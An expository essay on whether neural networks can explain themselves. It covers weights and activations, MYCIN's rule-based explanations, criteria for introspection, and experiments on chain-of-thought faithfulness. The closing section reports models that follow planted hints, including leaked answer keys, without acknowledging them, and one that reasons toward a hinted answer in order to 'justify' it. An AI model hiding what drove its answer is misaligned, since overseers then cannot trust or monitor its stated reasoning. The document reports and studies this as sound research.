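# Can neural networks explain themselves? Distributed learned changes and explicit self-accounts

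## How a network learns, and what an accurate self-explanation requires

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost anything, including themselves. A user can ask one how it worked out a sum, why it preferred one job applicant to another, or what it learned in training, and will usually get a fluent answer. Research on self-explanation examines whether such answers are true and, when they are, what inside the network makes them true.

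Attempts to build AI systems that explain themselves predate language models. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, included an explanation component, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks. Such systems apply explicit rules, so they can explain their advice by displaying the rule they used. A language model has no such rule to display, so if its explanation is correct, it must be correct for some other reason. Much of the research is a debate about what that reason is.

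### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate sampling step picks one and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so generating an essay takes one run per token.

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers when it runs. *Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the model answers, and a large model has billions of them. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from a particular input to produce its output, so changing one word of a question changes them. Very roughly, weights are like a person's habits, and activations are like their thoughts at a given moment.

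Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position a transformer maintains a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. *Attention* carries information between positions: for each token the model computes how strongly to draw on itself and every earlier token, and adds in the corresponding mixture. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, puts the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

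Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting values plus everything the earlier layers added. Layer 30 can therefore use what layer 10 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. So a network could in principle detect traces of its own processing and report them. However, the stream does not contain the weights that the layers apply to it, and an early layer can use a later layer's results only after they have produced an output token that is fed back in as input.

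### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The *loss* is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. A procedure known as backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these sensitivities is the gradient, and *gradient descent* moves every weight a small step against it:

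θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. One step might raise the probability to 0.21 and lower the loss to 1.56. After an enormous number of these steps the model can write, but the procedure never produces a sentence about what the model has learned.

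*Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on an already trained model, using a narrower set of data such as customer-service dialogues. The *weight difference* is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. It contains the whole effect of the extra training, usually as small changes to many weights.

Adjusting billions of weights is expensive, so researchers often train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) instead, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and freeze it. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model computes with

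W′ = W + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added directly. If d and k are both 4,096 and the rank r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter is convenient for research on self-explanation because it stores a learned change in a small object that researchers can attach, detach and inspect.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained rank-8 adapters to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character picks washing machines according to fixed preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price, and the training data contain only the choices, not the preferences. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of those preferences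 barely matched its own choices (0.25). Later in the run the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe anything. A model can therefore acquire a habit well before it can describe it. Smaller models in the same family, trained in the same way, never came to describe their preferences accurately.

### What a question about oneself can mean

Suppose a doctor gives a model a list of symptoms, adds that she suspects acid reflux, and gets back the diagnosis "acid reflux". (This example comes from *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Belinda Li.) The doctor now wants an explanation, which could mean any of three things.

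She might want to know which facts the model retrieved when it processed this input, which alternatives it represented, and in what order. The activations from that run determine the correct answer.

Or she might ask what caused the model to choose this output. If the correct answer is "because you suggested it", then deleting her suggestion should change the diagnosis, or at least make it less likely. A model could answer correctly without any information about its own layers.

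Finally, she might ask how training changed the model, such as whether a recent round of fine-tuning made it more inclined to follow a doctor's lead. Answering requires comparing the weights before and after that training, but only the later set is running when she asks.

People treat these as the same thing in conversation and in some of the literature. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, formalize part of the distinction. They write π for a model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to each continuation of each text, and θ for its weights. A model has *policy introspection* if it can accurately compute some fact about π, such as what it would answer, and *mechanistic introspection* if it can compute facts that also depend on θ, such as which internal circuit produced the answer. They tested only policy introspection, and describe mechanistic introspection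 as very limited even in large models. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and prefers "self-modeling" for predictions of one's own behaviour.

### Four routes to a correct report

A self-report can be true for very different reasons.

Most people who know their blood type are recalling what a laboratory once told them. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is likewise recalling a stored description. As Lindsey points out, the statement is correct because training put it there, and the model need not have inspected anything. If retraining changes the model's behaviour but not its stored description of that behaviour, the model will go on reporting the old fact. Fine-tuning might also store a new self-description as a by-product, even if no such description appears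 in the data. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that this could explain a result by Plunkett and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reported randomly assigned preferences with some accuracy.

You can know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat, whereas other people have to rely on your face, your words or a measurement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce privileged access. The counterpart in a network is *reading a present internal state*, in which a later part of the computation picks up information about an earlier part, and that information shapes the answer. Experimenters look for this by inserting a state into the activations and testing whether the model detects it, which some models sometimes do.

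A system can also answer a question about itself by *rerunning the computation* and reading off the result. A typist asked which finger hits the letter R may not know until she types it in the air. Similarly, a model asked for the second word of the reply it would give to some prompt can compute the start of the reply internally and extract the word. Naphade and colleagues set tasks of this sort, asking for anything up to the tenth word, and forbade written-out reasoning so that the model could not draft the reply first. Rerunning gives the outcome without showing how it was produced, so the typist finds out which finger moves but not how her brain selects it.

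The remaining route is *inference from outward behaviour or general knowledge*. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeper's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then report correctly whether she has a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. A model likewise relies on evidence available to others when it draws conclusions about itself from text it has already produced.

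A model can sometimes explain itself from general knowledge, without even needing the text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini model for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry of what human writers report. General knowledge will also produce true statements when the model happens to be typical. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the model giving them, as we would expect if much ordinary self-report came from general knowledge.

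The wording of a model's self-report doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model might say "your suggestion influenced my diagnosis" because it was trained on data about its own tendencies, because it detected a trace of the suggestion's effect in its activations, because it internally reran the diagnosis without the suggestion, or because it learned the widely published fact that language models tend to agree with their users.

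### The tests, and one report that divides them

Researchers have therefore tried to define the conditions a report must meet, besides being true, to count as introspection. They start from different views of how people know their own minds. On one philosophical view, people have an inner sense, or form higher-order thoughts about their own mental states. On another, they understand themselves by much the same inference they use to understand others.

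Comșa and Shanahan side with the inferential view. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting T that controls how random the sampling step is. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the sampler picks it with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a high T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The model has no direct access to T. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and judged HIGH. Both judgements were correct, and the temperature influenced them through the sentences,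 so by their definition this is a minimal kind of introspection.

Song and colleagues think this case is like the thermometer. They repeated the task with four newer models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance. Under their stricter definition, introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

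Lindsey's four criteria show where the elephant report fails. *Accuracy* requires the description to be true, and it was in the two runs above. *Grounding* requires the description to depend causally on the thing described, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The report meets this criterion too, but only weakly, given how a request for a crazy sentence affects it. *Internality* requires that this influence not pass through the model's own sampled output. The report fails this criterion because the influence passes only through the elephant sentence.

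The fourth criterion, *metacognitive representation*, excludes some reports that meet the other three. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations to push it towards the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", and the push would then make the next word "love". The report is true, grounded and internal, but the network had no representation of being in that state before it produced the word. Lindsey requires an internal representation of the state as such, something like "a thought about love", at or before the time of the report. His experiments ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, since a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He concedes that they don't directly demonstrate such a representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also applies all four criteria to its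 own task.

Li is interested in explanations people can use, and she asks for three properties. *Self-consistency* means that the model's descriptions match its behaviour or mechanisms. *Causality* means that changing either one changes the other, so training the diagnostic model to say that it ignores doctors' hunches should make it start ignoring them. *Privileged access* means that the model explains itself better than a second model could with equal resources and access to the first one's inputs and outputs. This is a little looser than internality because it lets the model write some intermediate text before it answers, as long as the second model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from that text alone.

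Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first is *privileged access*, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the report comes from representations about other representations.

| What the test asks | Lindsey | Li | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Taken for granted |
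| Does it depend on the state it describes? | Grounding | Causality | Part of privileged access |
| Is it out of an outsider's reach? | Internality | Privileged access | Privileged access |
| Does the network represent the state as its own state? | Metacognitive representation | Left out | Second-order computation |

The studies disagree about the third row because access is always privileged relative to some outsider, and they choose different outsiders. For Aoki and colleagues, the outsider sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Singh and colleagues check against a simple classifier that sees only the input. Li's outsider is another model with the same resources. The choice affects what counts as privileged access. Singh and colleagues count internal rerunning because an outsider can't recover the simulated reply from the prompt, while Li's definition excludes it because the other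 model may run the same simulation. The choice also matters for the preferences in the study by Plunkett and colleagues. Someone who sees a single conversation can't know them, but someone who may sample many of the model's choices can estimate them statistically, as the experimenters did.

Second-order computation is harder to define. Every layer of a transformer takes internal states as input, so second-order computation must require more than using those states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, but this isn't considered introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the requirement to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, in addition to using the values as an ordinary program does. They also describe a trivial mechanism that would pass every other test. It outputs "my activations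 were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector exceeds some threshold. This rule could detect tampering reliably, through a direct internal cause, without representing tampering.

No one has a direct test for the difference. Singh and colleagues don't claim to offer one, but they describe what would count as better evidence. A genuine monitor for abnormal processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the network should use its signal, for instance to hedge an answer. The monitor should also respond to the intervention rather than the cue. Researchers could test this with large activations that nobody tampered with and with tampering that leaves activation size unchanged. Li leaves the requirement out because she sees no obvious practical benefit to it for interpretability. The doctor wants to know whether her hunch swayed the diagnosis, and a threshold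 rule that answered correctly would be enough for that.

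## Why learning changes behaviour without writing down what changed

A doctor using the expert system MYCIN could ask for its reasons during a consultation and get a correct answer. MYCIN identified bacteria by applying if-then rules that its programmers had written with medical experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, a round Gram-negative bacterium (a coccus) is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8.

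Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program MYCIN explained its reasoning. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could turn any rule from code into a readable sentence. It also recorded every goal it pursued in each consultation, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. In one consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, along with the three facts it has already established and Rule 037, which needs the missing fact. The doctor then types HOW to find out where one of those facts came from, and MYCIN prints that the doctor supplied it and gives the number of the question.

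This worked because one part of the program ran Rule 037 and another part printed the same rule, so editing it changed both the advice and the explanation. But MYCIN's explanation routines never read the rule interpreter, the code that decided which rule to try next. Their programmers had built in their own understanding of how the interpreter worked, so if someone had rewritten it, the routines would have kept describing the old version.

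MYCIN also could not explain why a rule was true. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project, traces many of MYCIN's poor answers to this lack of "support knowledge". According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules were a condensed, procedural form of underlying models of disease, and only those models could justify them. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been a better label. Still, MYCIN could always correctly report which rule had produced its advice, while a neural network has no comparable rules to report.

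### Knowledge in the connections

We can write a network's computation as

y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, θ is the weights and y is the output. The semicolon marks a difference in role. The network receives x, and θ determines what it does with x. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million weights take part in the calculation, but only the 4,096 resulting numbers go on to the next layer. No step copies the matrix itself into the activations. If a user asks a language model about its weights, the question enters as x, and the model answers by running θ on it, with no operation for looking θ up.

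For the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, the basic difference between a program like MYCIN and a neural network is whether something must access knowledge before it has an effect (*Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, 2014). A rule in MYCIN has no effect until the interpreter accesses it, whereas a network's learned knowledge takes effect whenever activation passes through the relevant connections. He developed the point to explain unconscious knowledge in people, as when a chess expert makes a strong move and can say only that it came to mind.

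A trained network never had a source text, unlike ordinary compiled software. Much of that software can't print its rules either, since programmers usually compile their code into machine instructions and users never see the original. But Cleeremans argues that compiled code always existed in readable form first, whereas people pick up some regularities, such as patterns in spelling, that nobody ever made explicit to them. The contrast with compiled code is even clearer for networks because, as Barez and colleagues observe, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

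In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton built a small network and trained it on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Maria and Roberto belonged together. Yet after training, some of the internal units responded to nationality and others to age. Cleeremans (2011) describes this network as sensitive to nationality without knowing anything about nationality. It used the distinction to complete family relationships and could not use it for anything else.

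The activations represented the person's nationality, so Hinton could find it there, and another network trained on those activations could have found it too. But the weights of the next layer determined how nationality affected the answer, and no activation represented that. A system may therefore have access to the information it is using but not to the procedure that uses it.

### Redescription

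Cleeremans takes his description of this situation from *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), by the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. They wrote that what a network learns is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". (Cleeremans writes "for" instead of "to".) Dennett (1993) singles out this line in his reply, *Learning & Labeling*. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that learned representations stay implicit in the working of a network. Learning in the networks of the time ended there, but they thought a child goes on to turn the implicit knowledge into something it can use for other purposes, a process Karmiloff-Smith called *representational redescription*.

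Karmiloff-Smith divided this process into three phases, which the psychologist James McClelland (2021) describes in *Representational Redescription*, an appreciation of her work. In the first phase, a French-speaking child uses articles correctly and says "un mouchoir" for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". In the second, the child unconsciously starts to compare the procedures behind these uses, and may say "un de mouchoir" when she means exactly one. This is worse French, but it marks a distinction that her earlier speech ignored. In the third phase, the extra word disappears. The child sounds as she did at first, but according to Karmiloff-Smith she now relies on different representations, which she could become conscious of and use in planning what to say. McClelland stresses that Karmiloff-Smith thought success, not failure, drives this process, so a child has to master a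 skill before she can reflect on it. The washing-machine model of Atkinson and colleagues loosely followed this order.

If the first and third phases sound alike, an observer needs another way to tell them apart. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a man that does not exist. The psychologist Adele Abrahamsen, in a reply to the 1993 paper, imagines how one child's drawing might develop. At first the child can only follow her usual routine for drawing a person. Later she can leave off a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. She can now manipulate the parts of the skill that produced the ordinary drawing.

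Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubts that this requires redescription. The child had a concept of a leg all along, and may simply have gained a process that matches it to part of her drawing routine, without any new representation of the routine. Abrahamsen notes that in several domains children reach successive levels at about the same ages (three to four, five, and six to seven), which fits poorly with a theory that each skill develops on its own schedule. She did not think the data settled the matter.

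Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that an ability to redescribe comes first and makes language possible, but Dennett suggests that words come first. A toddler who mutters "Hot! Don't touch!" near a stove may hardly understand the phrase, but she has a label that she can repeat away from the stove and eventually think about. A polar bear deals expertly with snow but cannot think about snow in general because it has no words.

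If Dennett or Abrahamsen is right, a language model has an advantage over Hinton's network. It has learned words like "cautious" and "generous" from people's writing, and might apply them to itself without a special mechanism for redescription. It would still need a way to connect these words to habits stored in its weights.

In 2021, nearly three decades after Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's original paper, McClelland wrote that they still seemed correct about standard networks, which "do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge". This claim is more convincing for a transformer's weights than for its activations, because later layers can read the activations from the residual stream and use them for other purposes.

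### A network with an explicit task description

McClelland saw a first step towards redescription in his work with Andrew Lampinen. In an ordinary network, the skill of playing poker exists only as a set of weights. *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (Lampinen and McClelland, 2020) describes a system that also represents the task as a pattern of activation, which it works out from examples of play or from a description in words. A second network, called a hypernetwork, uses this pattern to adjust the weights of the network that plays the game. The weights therefore depend on an activation pattern, which is something networks are good at transforming.

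Lampinen and McClelland tested this on simple card games in which a player sees a two-card hand and places a bet. There were five games with eight variants each, and in half of the variants the aim was to lose. The system trained on 36 of the 40 variants, all except the four losing versions of poker. From the other games, it learned a general transformation that turns the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. When this transformation was applied to the pattern for poker, the system earned 85 per cent of the best possible score at losing, although it had only been trained to win at poker. Human players who had to make the same switch scored 64 per cent, the same as when they were trying to win.

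The system could also classify its task patterns, for example by whether a game was a kind of poker, which is a modest example of a network answering a question about what it is set up to do. Lampinen and McClelland compare the design to programming languages that let programs handle other programs as data, and they cite Clark and Karmiloff-Smith as an inspiration.

In another experiment, with polynomials instead of card games, they froze all the weights and let the system learn new tasks by adjusting only the task pattern. Everything it learned about a new task was then in a single pattern that other parts of the system could read. Learning can therefore leave an explicit trace if someone designs the network to confine the change to such a pattern, but ordinary training and fine-tuning spread the change through the weights.

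Much of the system's knowledge still remains implicit. The pattern for poker has its effect only through the hypernetwork, whose own weights are not described anywhere. The system also translates descriptions into weights, whereas a model explaining what it learned in training has to translate weights into a description. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes a system closer to this, which would take a network's weight structure, or its pattern of inputs and outputs, as data and place it in a space where the system can compare networks.

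McClelland points to a different gap. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory the learner does the redescribing, but here Lampinen did it by deciding that there should be task patterns and choosing which transformations to train. McClelland believes that people can do this for themselves, but he did not think any existing network architecture had captured this ability.

### A choice and a report that share one weight

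The smallest network that can both make a choice and report on it has three weights:

h = wx

c = ah

r = bh

Here x is the input, h is a hidden activation, c is the choice and r is the report. The choice and the report both depend on w, while a affects only the choice and b affects only the report. Let x, w and a equal 1 and b equal 0.5. Then c is 1 and r is 0.5. If we read the report as "half of my choice", it is exactly right with these values.

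Now train the choice towards 2, using the loss L = (c − 2)²/2 and a step size of 0.1. The gradients are

∂L/∂w = (c − 2)ax = −1

∂L/∂a = (c − 2)h = −1

∂L/∂b = 0

The last is zero because b does not affect the choice. After one step, w and a are both 1.1. The choice rises from 1 to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The report rises from 0.50 to 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, although an accurate report would now be 0.605. The report changed only because w changed, and the change in a does not affect it.

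Freezing one of the weights makes this clearer:

| Weights that training adjusts | Choice after one step | Report after one step | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| w and a | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.605 |
| w only | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| a only | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The choice has changed by exactly the same amount in the last two rows, but the report tracks that change perfectly in one row and not at all in the other. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell the two cases apart.

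So if training targets only the behaviour, a report can track what was learned only through parts it shares with the behaviour. Even then, the report may still be inaccurate, because how it responds to a change in h depends on b, which this training doesn't change. If b had been −0.5, the same training would have pushed the report down to −0.55 while the choice went up.

The report could follow the change in a if it took the finished choice as its input, with r = 0.5c. It would then stay correct no matter how w and a changed. A language model does something like this when it rereads its own answer before explaining it, or when it internally reruns a task to see what it would choose. Such a report gets the choice right but carries no information about whether w or a was responsible.

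Cleeremans (2011) imagines a thermostat that announces the temperature and its own decisions, and argues that this would not make it conscious, since the announcements are merely tacked on. They would still be accurate, because an engineer had connected the announcer to the right parts. In a trained network no engineer makes that connection, and gradient descent favours it only if accurate reports reduce the loss.

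In a real language model, behaviour and reports share far more than one weight, since the model uses the same weights to choose a washing machine and to describe its taste in washing machines. This may partly explain why some fine-tuned models can describe habits that their training data never mentioned. But the two tasks produce different activations, so a weight that strongly affects one may hardly affect the other. The toy network shows that training can make a report stop matching behaviour, but not how often this happens in a large model.

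### Can a system contain a full description of itself?

According to an old argument, complete self-knowledge is impossible because no system can contain a full description of itself. The description would need at least as much room as the whole system, and the system would need extra room for everything else in it. The description would also have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

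This is false. Consider the following instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction prints all of it, including the quotation marks. There is no infinite regress because the quoted words are both the text to be copied and a description of the part of the instruction outside the quotation marks. Programmers have used the same method in many languages to write programs that print their own complete code. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that for any computation that takes the text of a program as its input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own text.

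A self-printing program must be able to treat part of itself as text. MYCIN could do this with its rules, but a forward pass has no operation for reading out a weight. Self-printing programs therefore show only that it is logically possible for a system to contain a full description of itself, not that a language model can list its own weights.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, based on counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ shorter strings, so some strings have no shorter description, whatever code we use. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If a network's weights have no shorter description, any account shorter than the weights must leave something out.

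The 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, one of hundreds in the network, takes up about 268 million bits at 16 bits per weight. The residual stream at one token position has 4,096 numbers of the same precision, so it has room for 65,536 bits, or 1/4,096 as much. A written explanation of 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most about 8,300 bits.

Trained weights have structure that makes them compressible. Engineers often store them at lower precision with little effect on behaviour, and a low-rank adapter can hold the effect of some fine-tuning runs in a small fraction of the space. The part of a network that matters for a given question may have a short description, but an explanation that a person can read will nearly always be a summary.

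A summary such as "Your suggestion changed the diagnosis" leaves out almost everything that happened in the network, but it may be true and tell the doctor all they wanted to know. However, a reader cannot tell from the summary alone whether it left out something important. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model more careful in general but reckless whenever one rare phrase appears. "I became more careful" would accurately describe nearly all of the model's behaviour, but it would omit the recklessness, which users most need to know about.

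### Accounts that go stale

An account can also start out correct and become wrong. In the toy network, setting b to 0.55 after the first training step repairs the report, which becomes 0.605, exactly half of the choice. Training the choice for one more step towards 2 then raises both w and a to about 1.187 and the choice to 1.41. The report should now be 0.70, but it is 0.65 because the repair was correct only for the old value of a.

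Cleeremans describes a simulation in which something similar happens on a larger scale. One network learned to recognize the digits 0 to 9. A second network received the first one's hidden activations and learned to place a high bet when the first network was right and a low bet when it was wrong. The two networks trained together for 200 passes through the data. The second network did well at the start, fell to chance around the fortieth pass, and then improved along with the first.

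The second network did well early on by always betting low. An untrained digit network gets about one digit in ten right by luck, so a low bet is correct about 90 per cent of the time. As the digit network improves, this rule gets worse, and once that network recognizes half of the digits, the rule is no better than tossing a coin. The second network had in effect learned that the first one was always wrong, and this stopped being true. To recover, it had to learn which activation patterns went with right answers, while further training kept changing those patterns.

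Cleeremans takes the recovery as a model of knowledge becoming conscious. For self-explanation, it matters that the second network kept receiving the correct answers to its bets. A language model that learns to describe itself and is then fine-tuned again gets no such answers unless its developers provide them. Its description may change along with its behaviour through shared weights, or may stay the same. To be sure the description is current, developers have to check it against the model's new behaviour after each update and retrain the model to correct the description where the two disagree.

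## Explanations models give unaided, checked against what drove the answer

To check an explanation, researchers need independent evidence of what caused the behaviour. Psychologists have obtained such evidence with people by controlling the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance". Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence choices with smell.

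In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had picked to bring a particular word to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the target words from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these answers did not match the real effect. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For others, the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number actually influenced.

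Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process that led to it. On this view, their explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be plausible. If they are right, outsiders should make the same mistakes. Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also predicted no effect.

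These studies show that someone can remember a cause and still leave it out of a sincere explanation. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations partly because they expected wrong answers, so the results don't show how often people's explanations are wrong in everyday life.

### Planting a hint

The doctor who suggested acid reflux could test whether her suggestion affected the answer by deleting it and asking again. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test on *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes what people infer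 from this result but accepts that if an answer varies with a feature the reasoning never mentions, the reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a typical version of the design:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted option.
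4. Check whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of runs remaining after step 3 that pass step 4. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice and, unlike a shopper, it will have no memory of the first attempt, so they can identify individual answers that the hint probably changed. A few answers may still have changed by chance.

In April 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the design to two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Some prompts hinted at an answer by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, and others by including it in fake metadata. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. For more worrying hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer,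 the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

When models used a hint without mentioning it, their reasoning was on average substantially longer than when they mentioned it, so they weren't leaving it out to be brief. In one of Anthropic's examples, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to "fish", which is wrong, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. When Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing hinted wrong answers, the models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

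### Measurements from 2026

Young tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the hint:

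| What the hint stated | Influenced runs that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata tags list this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models mentioned an expert's opinion less often than a leaked answer key. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would suggest the reverse, since an expert's opinion is a very plausible reason to change an answer.

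R1 scored 74.8 per cent when Young retested it, compared with 39 per cent originally, so higher scores since 2025 may not mean that models have become more honest. Young gives three likely reasons for the change in R1's score: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the new judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as faithful. For the professor hint, the main judge gave 53.9 per cent and the second method gave 97.3 per cent on the same runs. Young (2026) therefore argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a model has no single, objective faithfulness rate. It is safer to compare scores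 within one study than between studies.

Most users read the final answer and not the reasoning before it, so they often miss what the model wrote about the hint. A rough keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answers may omit it just because they are short.

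Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on science questions that each could normally answer. They measured how often a model chose the hinted wrong option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Sometimes the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, quotes Claude Opus 4.8 concluding that the answer should be A and then writing "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

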